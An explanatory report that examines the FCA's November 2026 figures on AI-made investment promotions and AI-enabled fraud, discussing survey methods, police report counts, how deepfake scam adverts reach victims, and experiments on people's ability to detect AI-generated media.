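# The FCA's November 2026 figures on AI-generated investment promotions and AI-enabled investment fraud

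## What the FCA published in November 2026

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms and markets in the United Kingdom and decides which firms may offer financial services. On 26 November 2026 it issued a consumer warning about artificial intelligence (AI) in investment adverts and investment fraud, titled *Check the firm before you invest, FCA warns, as AI scams rise*. The FCA (2026) first reported that 33% of UK adults surveyed said they had seen an investment promotion in the past year that they thought involved AI. It also gave survey results on how well people think they can spot such scams and whether they would check a firm first, along with a count of fraud reports and an average loss per victim.

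The release is consumer advice that includes statistics. It advises people to look a firm up on Firm Checker, the FCA's online tool, before handing over money. Sheree Howard, the FCA's executive director of authorisations, gave the reason: "AI makes creating online scams easier and harder for people to identify."

### Promotions and authorisation

In this report, an "investment promotion" is any advert, post, video or message inviting people to invest, whether it comes from a bank or a criminal. UK law uses a narrower term, "financial promotion". Section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which gives the FCA most of its powers, bans anyone acting in the course of business from inviting or inducing people to invest, with listed exceptions.

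The simplest way to promote investments lawfully is to be an authorised firm. A business without authorisation can still promote an investment if an authorised firm approves the content, and since February 2024 the approving firm has generally needed specific FCA permission to approve promotions for others. The Treasury also sets exemptions by order, many of which depend on the audience. For example, a promotion that goes only to investment professionals, or to people who have certified that they are wealthy or experienced investors, can be exempt. Anyone who promotes investments outside these routes commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The ban also covers promotions from abroad that can have an effect in the UK and, since October 2023, promotions of most cryptoassets.

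Authorisation is a licence. A firm applies to the FCA (banks and insurers apply to the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England) and has to show that it has enough money, suitable people and a workable business model. The licence covers only named activities, so a firm with permission to sell insurance cannot manage investments without further permission. This is why Firm Checker shows both whether a firm is authorised and whether its permission covers the service on offer, as the FCA's *Protect yourself from scams* (2017) explains. Authorisation means that a regulator supervises the firm and that customers can usually take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but not that an investment is good. People who deal with an unauthorised firm mostly cannot take complaints to the Ombudsman.

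Section 21 applies in the same way however a promotion is made. An authorised fund manager who uses AI to generate a cartoon narrator for an advert acts lawfully, so long as the advert meets the standard in the FCA's rulebook of being fair, clear and not misleading. An unauthorised trader who touts for clients on social media may be committing an offence even without using AI. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. A deepfake of a television presenter recommending a sham trading platform is both an unlawful promotion and a fraud. The 33% finding covers promotions that people believe used AI, whether lawful or not, so it would include respondents who noticed either the fund manager's cartoon or the deepfake.

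### The figures

Actuarial Post's *Check the firm before you invest as AI scams rise* appears to reproduce the release and contains the full set of figures. The financial years in the table run from 1 April to 31 March.

| Figure | Source | Population | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% say they saw an investment promotion they believe used AI | FCA survey | UK adults | Past year |
| 56% say the same | FCA survey | Under-35s | Past year |
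| 62% say they could identify an investment scam that used AI | FCA survey | UK adults | At time of survey |
| 74% say the same | FCA survey | Under-35s | At time of survey |
| 49% believe they could spot the use of AI in video or audio of a well-known person | FCA survey | UK adults | At time of survey |
| 38% would check that a firm is FCA-authorised before investing | FCA survey | Under-35s | At time of survey |
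| 73% would do so | FCA survey | Over-65s | At time of survey |
| Reports mentioning AI rose from 193 to 956 | Report Fraud | Fraud reports from England, Wales and Northern Ireland | 2024/25 to 2025/26 |
| £28,188 average loss | Probably Report Fraud | Investment fraud victims, with or without AI | 2025/26 |

Survey respondents who thought they had seen a fake promotion featuring a well-known person most often named Martin Lewis, the consumer-finance journalist and broadcaster. The FCA gave no figure for this result.

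The FCA reported figures on exposure, confidence and checking for under-35s, but only on checking for over-65s. For adults as a whole, it reported exposure and confidence but not checking. The contrast between 38% and 73% therefore compares the youngest and oldest adults, with no checking figure for people aged 35 to 65.

The release is loosely worded on the figures in the last two rows of the table. The FCA presented the first figures, 193 and 956, as reports of investment fraud that mention suspected use of AI. The City of London Police had published these numbers twelve weeks earlier, on 3 September, alongside their first annual assessment of fraud reports. Report Fraud's *City of London Police intelligence assessment highlights emerging fraud trends* gives them as totals for all reports in which victims identified AI as a factor, and describes investment fraud as the largest part of those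 reports. If the police description is right, there were fewer than 956 AI-related investment fraud reports in 2025/26, and the FCA used the total for all fraud types as the figure for investment fraud alone. The table follows the police description because the police collect and counted the reports.

The release gives no source for the £28,188 average. It probably comes from police data, because it directly follows the police count and covers the same financial year. The average is for victims of investment fraud in general, not just cases involving AI, although the headline about AI scams could easily lead readers to think otherwise.

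Some press coverage confused the two sources. In Professional Adviser's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026), Jack Roach attributed both the rise in reports and the average loss to "the FCA's research". Those figures came from reports made to the police, which the FCA had no part in gathering, while the FCA's own research was the survey. The mistake is easy to make because the release opens by announcing new FCA research and gives the police figures in the next paragraph.

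### What is known about the survey

The Actuarial Post text does not name a survey company or give the sample size, the dates, the question wording, the mode (online, telephone or face to face) or the weighting used to bring the sample into line with the population. These details have not been established, but the FCA may still have published them. It tends to put such details in the notes to editors at the foot of a release, and reprints often drop the notes.

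Kantar, a large market research company, may well have run the survey. The only hint is that its name appears in the keywords attached to Investment Week's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026), a version of Roach's story for a sister publication. The keywords also include the investment platforms AJ Bell and InvestEngine, so a keyword shows only that a name had some connection with the story.

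The FCA's other surveys don't show how it obtained the November figure, because it uses very different methods for different purposes. For *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, FCA staff ran a survey through Attest, an online research platform, on a single day, 24 July 2026. For Financial Lives, the FCA's large recurring study of UK adults, researchers draw addresses at random and send invitations by post, so that people who would never sign up to a survey panel can still be selected. The 2024 edition had 17,950 respondents, according to the FCA. A figure of 33% from a survey like Financial Lives would deserve much more trust than the same figure from a one-day online poll, and the November figure could have come from either method or something in between.

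The contrasts in the release are much larger than the likely sampling error. In a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error around a proportion *p* is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the FCA had 2,000 respondents, the margin on the 33% figure would be about two percentage points either way, and with 1,000 it would be about three. With 500 respondents under 35, the margin on that group's 56% would be a little over four points. Even with only 100 people in each age group, the margin on the 35-point difference between 38% and 73% would be about 13 points.

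The formula assumes random selection, though, so the missing details could seriously affect the result. Online panels consist of volunteers, who probably spend more time online than average and so see more online adverts, which would push the 33% up. Neither a bigger sample nor weighting by age, sex and region would correct this, because panel members may still be online more than other people of the same age, sex and region. The wording of the question could matter just as much. Someone who has just read a description of deepfake adverts may recall a dubious video they would otherwise have forgotten, or may reinterpret an ordinary advert as a deepfake.

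In the survey, "the past year" means the year before the respondent answered. If the fieldwork took place in October 2026, that year began in October 2025, and only about half of it falls within 2025/26, the year covered by the police count, which ended on 31 March.

### Report Fraud

Report Fraud is the police service for reporting fraud and cyber crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The City of London Police runs it. The force covers London's financial district and leads on economic crime for the whole country. According to Action Fraud's *Report Fraud service goes live*, Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud on 4 December 2025.

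A victim files a report online or by telephone and receives a police crime reference number. An analysis team then assesses the report and directs it to the right place. Report Fraud does not investigate cases itself, so the 956 is a count of what people told the police and can include reports in which no detective has established that AI was involved. The City of London Police made clear at the service's public launch in January 2026 that businesses can also use it, so a report does not necessarily represent a person.

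Report Fraud does not cover Scotland and directs people there to call Police Scotland on 101. The survey covers adults across the whole UK. A woman in Glasgow who saw a deepfake advert could therefore be counted in the 33%, but if she lost money to it, her report should not be among the 956. Leaving Scotland out has little effect on the total. Scotland has about 8% of the UK's population, so if Scots reported AI-related fraud at the same rate as everyone else, a UK-wide count would be roughly 1,040.

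The difference in what the figures count is far larger. The UK has around 55 million adults, so 33% of them is about 18 million people, compared with 956 reports. The two numbers are consistent, but dividing one by the other would not give the odds that an AI-made promotion defrauds the person who sees it. Most of the 18 million may have scrolled past, some saw lawful adverts, and some will have been wrong about the AI. The 956 reports also leave out victims who never went to the police or never suspected AI.

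## What it means that a third of adults say they saw an AI-made promotion

The 33% is the share of adults who say they saw an investment promotion in the past year that they think used AI. The FCA's survey could not have measured how many actually saw one, because people can only report what they noticed and still remember.

The FCA maintains the difference in its main sentence with two hedges, "say they have seen" and "believe used". Professional Adviser dropped the first and reported that a third of adults "have seen" a promotion they believe used AI. The FCA was less careful about younger adults. In the text that Actuarial Post carried, it called under-35s "the most exposed", although it had found only that 56% of them believe they have seen such a promotion. They may well be the most exposed, but a survey of beliefs can't establish that.

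The 33% includes adults who saw lawful adverts, so it doesn't measure how many came across a scam, and far fewer lost money. According to the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026), 34,673 people reported investment fraud of any kind that year. Even if nine in ten victims never reported it, there would have been about 350,000 victims, or 2% of the roughly 18 million adults the 33% represents.

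### Hard cases

Believed and actual exposure come apart in both directions, as these five promotions illustrate.

| Promotion | Did AI help to make it? | Would a viewer say it used AI? | Is it a fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of a celebrity recommending a sham trading platform | Yes | Only if they spot the fake or hear about it later | Yes |
| Authorised firm's advert with an AI-made picture | Yes | If the picture looks artificial or has a label | No |
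| Advert with text from a chatbot | Yes | Hardly ever | Could be either |
| Genuine video of a fund manager with a stiff manner and bad lip-sync | No | Some viewers would, wrongly | No |
| Human-made advert for an "AI trading" product | No | Depends how they read the question | Could be either |

A viewer who is completely fooled by a deepfake will answer no when asked whether they have seen an AI-made promotion. Believed exposure therefore leaves out the people in most danger, at least until they learn the promotion was fake, but includes everyone who recognised the fake and scrolled past.

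With AI-written text, it is also unclear how much AI a promotion has to contain before it counts. Advertising platforms now offer tools that write copy and generate pictures, and they use machine learning to choose who sees each advert. If all of that counts, actual exposure among people who use the internet must be close to 100%, and the survey question has little use. A more useful definition covers only promotions in which AI generated or substantially altered what the viewer sees or hears, though this still includes a lot of lawful advertising.

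The figure may include people who saw adverts for "AI trading" products, depending on how the question was worded. Someone who remembers an advert for a bot that "uses AI to beat the market" could reasonably say they saw an investment promotion that used AI, even if a person wrote and filmed all of it. They would be less likely to say so if asked about an "AI-generated" promotion. The FCA referred to promotions that used AI when reporting the figure for all adults, and to AI-generated promotions when reporting the figure for under-35s. Both figures presumably come from the same question, so it is unclear which wording respondents saw.

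People can also correctly recognise an advert as fake but wrongly assume it was made with AI. Martin Lewis, the name that came up most often in the survey, has said for years that he doesn't do adverts, so anyone who knows this can tell that an advert with his face on it is fake without examining the video. Scammers don't need AI to make such adverts. Lewis sued Facebook in 2018 over scam adverts that used his name and photograph, before deepfakes were a common tool of fraud. The survey result is therefore good evidence that people associate him with fake promotions, but weaker evidence that they have seen deepfakes of him.

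### From advert to payment

Report Fraud describes a case from the police assessment in which a victim invested money after seeing a social media video where a celebrity appeared to promote an investment. The victim then saw apparent profits on a platform and was encouraged to invest more. The victim only later found warnings suggesting that the video was AI-generated and part of a scam.

The video is usually part of a campaign aimed at very large numbers of people. The National Assessment Centre (2026), part of the National Crime Agency, reports that criminals who target individuals with investment fraud use generative AI to produce videos and websites designed to engage as many victims as possible. Deepfakes aimed at large businesses are more tailored. In February 2024, criminals recreated a company's employees in a virtual meeting and got a finance worker to transfer £20 million.

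The criminals can then buy adverts to reach an audience. The FCA's consumer guide *Crypto investment scams* (2018, updated February 2026) says that fraudsters tend to advertise on social media. The consumer organisation Which? (2025) cites a count by the media research firm Fenimore Harper of one campaign on Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Advertisers spent more than £21,000 in one month on over 250 adverts with deepfakes of the politician Keir Starmer. Each advert cost roughly £84, so the advertisers lose little when Meta takes one down. Faye Lipson's *Investment scams surge* describes the same approach with AI-generated videos of Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, and fake trading firms.

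Clicking typically leads to a page that asks for a name and telephone number. It can also bring more scam adverts, because Meta's system chooses adverts based on a user's interests, as Which? found in leaked company documents. The fraud then tends to move into private messages. The National Assessment Centre names WhatsApp and Telegram, which criminals like because victims already know the apps and the police find it harder to detect crime there.

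The first payment is often small. The platform then shows fake profits to persuade the victim to make a second, larger payment, although the first has already gone to a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet that the criminals control. Many victims discover the fraud when they try to withdraw money and can't. Some then hear from a supposed lawyer or investigator who offers to get the money back for a fee. This second scam is known as recovery fraud.

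In the police case, only the video clearly involved AI. Fake profits and pressure to pay in more are much older than deepfakes, and the National Assessment Centre thinks criminals currently use generative AI to improve existing frauds, not to create new ones. AI can also be used at later stages, and the police mention cloned voices, fake websites and chatbots. But the FCA's question about promotions covers only the initial advert, and most people who see one go no further.

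The case also shows that the same person can give different answers at different times. If this victim had taken the FCA's survey a week after paying, they would probably have said they had seen no AI-made promotion, or at least not this one. After reading the warnings they would have said yes, because they learned about the AI from the warnings, not from the video.

### How much actual exposure could produce 33%

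A simple formula connects the two kinds of exposure. Let *e* be actual exposure, *h* the share of exposed people who notice the AI and remember it when asked, and *f* the share of unexposed people who wrongly say yes. Then:

observed share = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The first term covers people who saw an AI-made promotion and say so, and the second covers people who saw none but think they did. The FCA published only the observed share, and very different combinations of the other three values produce that same share. The values below are invented.

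| Actual exposure (*e*) | Exposed who say yes (*h*) | Unexposed who say yes (*f*) | Correct yes answers, as share of adults | Mistaken yes answers, as share of adults | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 5% | 32.0% | 1.0% | 33.0% |
| 33% | 60% | 20% | 19.8% | 13.4% | 33.2% |
| 22% | 80% | 20% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 33.2% |

With 80% exposure, almost everyone who says yes is right, but most people who saw an AI-made promotion didn't notice it or have forgotten it. With 22% exposure, nearly half of the yes answers are mistaken. In the middle row, the survey total is right by luck, because the number of people who wrongly say yes equals the number who were exposed but say no.

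Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test. Rearranged, it gives actual exposure as (observed share − *f*) ÷ (*h* − *f*), provided *h* is larger than *f*. For a medical test, researchers can find *h* and *f* by testing people whose condition they already know. Here, they could show one group a feed that contains AI-made investment adverts and another group a feed that contains none, then ask both groups some months later what they saw. Ordinary detection experiments, in which people judge a clip as soon as they see it, are not enough to measure *h* and *f* fully because they leave out inattention and forgetting.

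Without such a study, the 33% figure puts almost no limits on actual exposure. Exposure must be at least 33% if nobody says yes by mistake, but it could be zero if a third of unexposed people do. Neither extreme is likely, but the range between them is wide.

The formula also ignores people who miss a real deepfake but on another day take a genuine video for a fake, and so correctly answer yes for the wrong reason. If exposed people mistake genuine videos for fakes as often as unexposed people do, this adds about two points to the observed share in the first row of the table and about one point in the last. That is small next to the uncertainty about *h* and *f*.

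The FBI's 2025 figures are weak, indirect evidence that people often fail to notice AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that only US$632 million of the US$8.6 billion lost to investment scams was confirmed as AI-assisted, and concludes that most victims can't recognise AI's part in the crime. That could be true, but the figures would be the same if most of the scams didn't use AI.

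Sampling error is a minor problem compared with not knowing *h* and *f*. If *h* were known to be 40% and *f* to be 5%, as in the first row, the two-point margin from a random sample of 2,000 would put actual exposure between 74% and 86%. Without knowing *h* and *f*, both 80% and 22% are possible. A sample of 200,000 would shrink the sampling margin to a fraction of a point, but it wouldn't rule out either figure.

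### Memory and the wording of the question

The FCA had asked about promotions before, in a survey with published methods. In its *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), 3,924 adults answered questions about where they had seen or heard an advert or promotional message for each of eight financial products in the last 12 months. Three of the eight were clearly investments, including contracts for difference (CFDs), which are bets on price movements.

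| Product | Seen or heard anywhere | Seen online | Not seen | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrencies or cryptoassets | 39% | 27% | 42% | 19% |
| A "low risk, high return" opportunity, such as whisky or watches | 29% | 17% | 48% | 23% |
| CFDs or spread betting | 17% | 10% | 56% | 27% |

Around a fifth to a quarter of people didn't know whether they had seen an advert for these products. It is much harder to tell whether AI made an advert, so more people answering honestly should say they don't know. The FCA's November release gives no "don't know" figure. Perhaps the question about AI didn't offer that option, in which case some people will have guessed.

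Excluding "don't know" answers can change a survey's result considerably. If the FCA had excluded them in 2024, the crypto figure would have risen from 39% to 48% and the "low risk, high return" figure from 29% to 38%. The FCA often excludes them in Financial Lives when it considers the answer uninformative. If a fifth of respondents in the November survey said "don't know" and the FCA left them out before calculating the 33%, only about 26% of all adults would have said yes.

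Respondents also had to recall adverts from a whole year. Most people who scrolled past a dubious video in January will have forgotten it by October, which lowers *h*. Telescoping, in which people remember an event as more recent than it was, has the opposite effect, because they may report a deepfake from 18 months ago as seen in the past year. A question about the past week or month would reduce forgetting, but fewer people would have an advert to report.

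In Financial Lives, the FCA named each product, usually with examples, and listed places where an advert might have appeared, such as television, search engines, social media, posters and text messages. Prompts like these help people remember adverts they would otherwise forget. They can also encourage people to say they saw one, particularly when the question is "where have you seen" an advert rather than "have you seen" one. The wording of the November question could have had either effect.

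A person who saw one suspicious advert all year counts the same towards the 33% as a person who sees one every evening. Financial Lives included a follow-up question on frequency, and only 7% said they had seen a lot of crypto adverts on Facebook. The share was the same for YouTube and for search engines.

The FCA describes its Financial Lives survey as a record of "what consumers think, feel and know", and warns that results may differ from market data that don't rely on recollection. It also chose not to ask people in that survey whether the promotions they had seen complied with the rules. Respondents to the November survey had to judge whether a promotion was made with AI, which is at least as difficult as judging compliance.

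Still, the older figures help put the 33% in proportion. In 2024, the share of adults who recalled a promotion for at least one of the three investment products must have been between 39% (if the three groups overlapped completely) and 85% (if they didn't overlap). If recall was similar in 2026, the 33% who say they saw an AI-made promotion would make up between four and eight in ten of those who remember any investment promotion. This estimate is rough because the three products don't include ordinary shares and funds, but even the lower end would mean that suspicion of AI is now common among people who notice investment adverts.

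### Why the figure is higher for under-35s

Under-35s make up a little over a quarter of UK adults. If 56% of them said yes, and 33% of all adults did, then about 24% of people aged 35 and over must have said yes. The gap between the two age groups is therefore about 32 points, larger than the 23-point gap between the published figures for under-35s and all adults.

Younger people might see more AI-made promotions because they spend more time online, or they might be readier to conclude that a promotion is AI-made. The formula helps a little in choosing between these explanations. If both age groups were equally good at noticing AI and equally prone to false alarms, the gap in actual exposure would be the reported 32-point gap divided by (*h* − *f*). Since *h* − *f* can't be more than 1, actual exposure would have to differ by at least 32 points. With a more realistic *h* − *f* of 0.5, it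 would have to differ by 64 points, for example 80% of under-35s and 16% of everyone else.

Financial Lives gives little sign of a gap like that. The FCA reported the share of each age group that had seen an online promotion for any of the eight products:

| Age | Saw an online promotion for any of the eight products |
|---|---|
| 18–24 | 58% |
| 25–34 | 63% |
| 35–44 | 63% |
| 45–54 | 63% |
| 55–64 | 61% |
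| 65–74 | 53% |
| 75 and over | 30% |

The share of adults who say they saw an AI-made promotion barely changes with age until people reach their mid-sixties. The FCA thought that differences in internet use probably explained the variation between groups. That fits the sharp fall among the over-75s, and it gives no reason to expect 30-year-olds to see far more of these promotions than 50-year-olds.

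This comparison is imperfect because the eight products include "buy now, pay later" credit and claims management, which have nothing to do with investing, and the data are two years older. The yes/no measure also doesn't measure how often people see promotions. A 25-year-old who sees fifty a year counts the same as a 55-year-old who sees five, but has many more chances to see one made by AI. Time online could therefore matter more than the table suggests.

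Even so, exposure probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because equal exposure could produce it under plausible assumptions. If 60% of both groups saw an AI-made promotion, the younger figure would be 56% with *h* at 80% and *f* at 20%, and the older figure would be 24% with *h* at 37% and *f* at 5%. Under-35s would then be better at noticing AI but also more likely to see it where there is none. The most likely explanation is that under-35s are both more exposed and more suspicious, but we can't tell from the published figures how much each contributes.

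Familiarity with AI may explain the difference in suspicion. An FCA survey of 18- to 40-year-olds who own or are considering investments found that four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. It also found that 56% trust AI tools, a figure that matches the exposure figure by coincidence. People who make pictures and text with AI learn what the results look like and may start to suspect AI everywhere. Some might also count a chatbot's suggestion to buy a fund as a promotion that used AI.

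### Counts of scam adverts

Counts of adverts don't depend on what people remember, so they are a useful check on actual exposure. But the available counts mostly cover scams and leave out lawful adverts made with AI.

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates advertising in the UK, runs an alert system for scam adverts in paid online space. According to the ASA's *A year in scams*, it received 2,589 reports of potential scams in 2025 and sent 169 alerts to platforms. It found that scammers who use celebrities increasingly rely on AI-generated images and deepfake videos, mostly to sell cryptocurrencies and other investments. This is good evidence that such adverts reach people in the UK, but it doesn't measure how often they do, because very few people who see a scam advert will look for the regulator's form and fill it in.

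The platforms' own totals are far larger. Google removed more than 602 million adverts for scam-related breaches in 2025 and suspended over 4 million accounts for scam-related activity, according to its *Ads Safety Report*. Meta told Which? during 2025 that it had removed more than 134 million scam adverts. Media Street reports a full-year figure of 159 million, 92% of which Meta caught before any user reported them.

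These totals count enforcement actions, not how many people saw the adverts. They include adverts that Google blocked before anyone saw them, and they miss a deepfake that runs undetected for a month. A rise in removals can mean more scams or better filters. None of the totals gives separate figures for AI-made investment adverts or for the UK.

In 2024 Google permanently suspended more than 700,000 advertiser accounts over scams that used AI to impersonate public figures, and it said that reports of this kind of advert fell by 90%. If that is right, exposure to these adverts on Google's services may have dropped a good deal before the FCA's survey began. But people only report scams they recognise, so reports would also fall if the fakes became more convincing.

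*The Scam Ad Machine* (Corrons, Karabeyli and colleagues, 2026), a study by Gen, the company that owns the Norton antivirus brand, analysed about 14.5 million adverts that ran on Meta's platforms in the EU and UK over 23 days. Nearly one in three pointed to a scam, phishing or malware. These 4.51 million scam adverts accounted for less than 3% of impressions, the number of times adverts appeared on someone's screen. Norton's *Meta scam ads* puts their impressions at about 304 million out of 10.76 billion. Each scam advert appeared 67 times on average, compared with more than 1,000 times for other adverts. Gen sells protection against scams, so it has an interest in a large number, and its headline figure of one in three is the larger of the two shares.

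Exposure depends on the number of impressions. At the rate Gen found, Meta's platforms alone would produce about nine scam impressions a year for each of the roughly 520 million people in the EU and the UK. The study covers scams of all kinds, and the share that were AI-made investment promotions is unknown. If it was one in ten, which is purely a guess, the average would be a little under one a year per person. If those impressions were spread at random, about 60% of people would see at least one in a year.

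Meta's system sends more adverts to people who have clicked before, so the same number of impressions would reach fewer people than if the adverts spread at random. But the estimate also leaves out YouTube, TikTok, X and every lawful advert with an AI-made picture or voice. It is therefore quite plausible that actual exposure is well above 33% and that a good part of it goes unnoticed, although changing the one-in-ten guess would change the answer a lot.

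The platforms could measure exposure much better than this, because they record which adverts they show to which accounts. For every deepfake that Meta or Google takes down, the company could work out how many people in the UK had already seen it.

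## Confidence in spotting AI scams, and checking the firm

Noticing an AI-made promotion depends partly on skill, but the FCA only asked people to rate their own, and 62% of adults said they could identify an investment scam that used AI. To measure ability, researchers would have to show people real and fake material and count how often they are right. People who can't recognise a deepfake can still look up a firm before they pay, and even those who spot most fakes have reason to check, because they can lose their savings to one they miss.

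The FCA asked people how confident they were in spotting AI scams and whether they would check a firm. It didn't test their ability or observe whether they check, so evidence on both has to come from other sources.

### Why 62% and 49% differ

Fewer adults (49%) thought they could tell whether AI had generated or altered a video or voice recording of a well-known person. In the text carried by Actuarial Post, the FCA said that confidence "is lower when a well-known person is involved".

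The two questions can't establish that, because one is about recognising a scam and the other is about recognising AI in a recording of a celebrity. To isolate the effect of fame, the FCA would also need to ask about recordings of unknown people, and it reported no such question. Fame may even help people recognise AI. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), a paper on how people judge deepfake videos, cites earlier work in which people did better than detection software on videos of celebrities.

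A likelier explanation is that a scam offers more clues than a recording. In MoneySavingExpert's guide *Martin Lewis scam adverts*, Kit Sproson describes fake videos in which the presenter seems to promise at least £35,000 a month from a £200 investment in "Quantum AI". A viewer can reject that offer because of the promise alone, even if the video is flawless. Someone judging only a recording has just the face and voice to go on, and also has to recognise a genuine recording as genuine. People can reasonably feel confident about spotting a scam but not about judging a recording, and at least 13% of adults must have answered that way.

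### Martin Lewis

Martin Lewis, the person respondents most often named as appearing in suspected fakes, is a journalist who founded the consumer website MoneySavingExpert in 2003. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Martin Lewis says Meta scam ads stealing his name are 'worse than ever'* that his ITV programme has an average audience of 2.5 million and his website's weekly email has about 9.5 million subscribers. Many of them follow him for advice about money, so his face is more useful to an investment scammer than that of an equally famous actor.

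Lewis also came first in police data from before the survey. In 2024, Action Fraud received 537 reports about adverts that used someone else's name, and according to Tobitt 44% of them involved Lewis, just ahead of Elon Musk at 40%. His warnings about fake adverts may add to his lead in the survey, since people who have heard them will think of him first when asked about such adverts.

Lewis settled his lawsuit against Facebook in 2019, after the company agreed to give £3 million to a new anti-scam project and to build a tool for reporting scam adverts. The adverts continued. In the BBC's *Martin Lewis says deepfake scam of him is 'frightening'*, he said scam adverts had used him for years, but a new one was the first he had seen with deepfake video. In April 2026 he called the problem "worse than ever", and Puri's July article *'I'm Losing This Battle'* (2026) takes its title from his words.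 He blames the platforms' business model more than the technology. Television companies and newspapers vet adverts before running them, and he thinks social media companies could employ people to do the same.

Martin Lewis's rule that he doesn't do adverts, which he repeated to LBC, protects only people who remember it. One reader quoted in the MoneySavingExpert guide remembered reading that Lewis doesn't endorse such schemes only after he had tried to pay £200 and his bank had declined the payment. Another reader's 85-year-old mother, who didn't know the rule, was filling in her details and wouldn't believe it was a scam, because "Martin Lewis says it's a good money-earner".

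The rule is also of little use for other celebrities. Which? lists Musk, Richard Branson, Lewis, Piers Morgan and the politicians Keir Starmer and Nigel Farage among scammers' favourite faces for deepfakes. Musk and Branson do promote their own businesses, so a viewer can't dismiss a video just because one of them is selling something.

### How well people detect AI-made media

Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recent experiment on video, reported in *Fooling the Mind Twice*. They recruited 110 English speakers aged 20 to 50 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant judged 40 videos with sound, half of them fake, from a research collection called FakeAVCeleb, and learned after each answer whether the video was real. Participants then judged the same 40 videos again in a new order, and later repeated the procedure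 with 40 videos from a second collection, the Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC).

| Result | FakeAVCeleb, first viewing | FakeAVCeleb, second viewing | DFDC, first viewing | DFDC, second viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 63% | 68% | 60% | 68% |
| Fakes taken for real | 49% | 39% | 53% | 39% |
| Real videos taken for fake | 24% | 25% | 28% | 25% |

Random guessing would get 50% right. On first viewing, participants did somewhat better but missed about half of the fakes. On second viewing, after learning which videos were fake, they still took nearly four in ten of the fakes for real. Warning people about a particular deepfake may therefore protect them less than one would hope.

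An earlier experiment, *Is this real?*, had almost the same result. People correctly judged 50% of the deepfakes and 75% of the real videos, or 63% overall. The agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on one choice of clips. But the videos Hashmi and colleagues used come from collections that are several years old, and AI video has improved a great deal since, so people would probably do worse with current deepfakes.

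AI-generated voices may be even harder to spot. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people listened to human and AI-generated voices of the kind criminals might use in telephone scams, and classified only 37.5% correctly. They did worse than guessing because the AI voices consistently misled them by imitating the features they took as signs of a human speaker. However, the sample was probably tiny. Asked how their confidence had changed during the task, 54.5% of participants said it had fallen, 22.7% said it had risen and 22.7% reported no change, percentages that fit a group of just 22 people. The experiment is good evidence that a cloned voice can fool people, but the 37.5% is a rough figure.

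Still portraits are a clear exception to these poor results. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reanalyses data from an experiment in which young adults each judged 20 pictures. They were right about 86% of the real photographs and 85% of the AI-generated ones. Accuracy was 89% for pictures from Google's Imagen 3 and 80% for those from ChatGPT-4o. Both generators are now out of date, but young people can clearly become good at recognising the output of particular programs, at least when they have time to study a face.

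Older studies mostly found lower accuracy. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a large study across several countries, published in 2024, in which people often did no better than chance with images, audio and text, and tended to think AI-made material was human-made. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) reports an experiment in which three ways of teaching people to recognise synthetic faces all improved their accuracy and made them more confident.

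Detection software can do much better than people, but not reliably. Hashmi and colleagues cite accuracies between 87.5% and 97.5% for specialised detectors on the FakeAVCeleb videos. The detector in *Is this real?* classified only 49% of videos correctly, because it labelled 86% of the real ones as fake.

### Whether confidence predicts accuracy

Hashmi and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence from 0% to 100% after both viewings. Their average confidence was about 78% for FakeAVCeleb and 77% for DFDC, about 12 or 13 points above their accuracy. They were overconfident even though the experimenters had corrected their mistakes throughout the first viewing.

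A group can be overconfident on average while its most confident members are still the best at the task. That was true to a small degree for FakeAVCeleb, where the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.36 (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Squaring the correlation shows that about 13% of the variation in accuracy went along with confidence. For DFDC, the same 110 people showed a correlation of 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the 1,667 young adults who judged portraits, the correlation was 0.38. In the voice experiment, confidence didn't consistently go with being right, and some people were very sure of wrong answers in both directions.

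Confidence is therefore a weak guide to ability, and for some material it is no guide, perhaps because people rarely find out about their mistakes. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) suggests that people remember the fakes they caught but don't notice the ones that fooled them. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits investment adverts well, because someone who scrolls past a convincing deepfake without clicking will never learn that it was fake.

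### What the experiments mean for the survey

The FCA's 62% is a share of people, while the 63% accuracy for video is a share of answers, so their similarity doesn't show that people judge their own ability about right.

Comparing the survey answers with the test scores requires a standard for when "I could tell" is true, such as being right about at least 80% of videos. If scores followed a bell curve with the average and spread that Hashmi and colleagues found on first viewing, about 10% of people would meet that standard for FakeAVCeleb and about 4% for DFDC. Both figures are far below the 49% of adults who think they could judge a recording of a well-known person. A lower standard would narrow the gap, and familiarity with the celebrity might too, but many of the 49% are probably wrong about their ability.

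The 62% figure is harder to fault because no experiment described here tested whether people can recognise an investment scam, with its promises and pressure to pay. Someone who is very bad at spotting AI may still recognise scams well.

When fakes are rare, even people who are fairly good at spotting them will wrongly suspect many genuine videos. Half of the videos in these experiments were fake, but suppose only one video promotion in 20 is a deepfake. Someone who judged 1,000 promotions with the error rates from the first viewing of FakeAVCeleb would catch about half of the 50 deepfakes and wrongly suspect about 230 of the 950 genuine videos. Only about one in ten of their suspicions would be correct.

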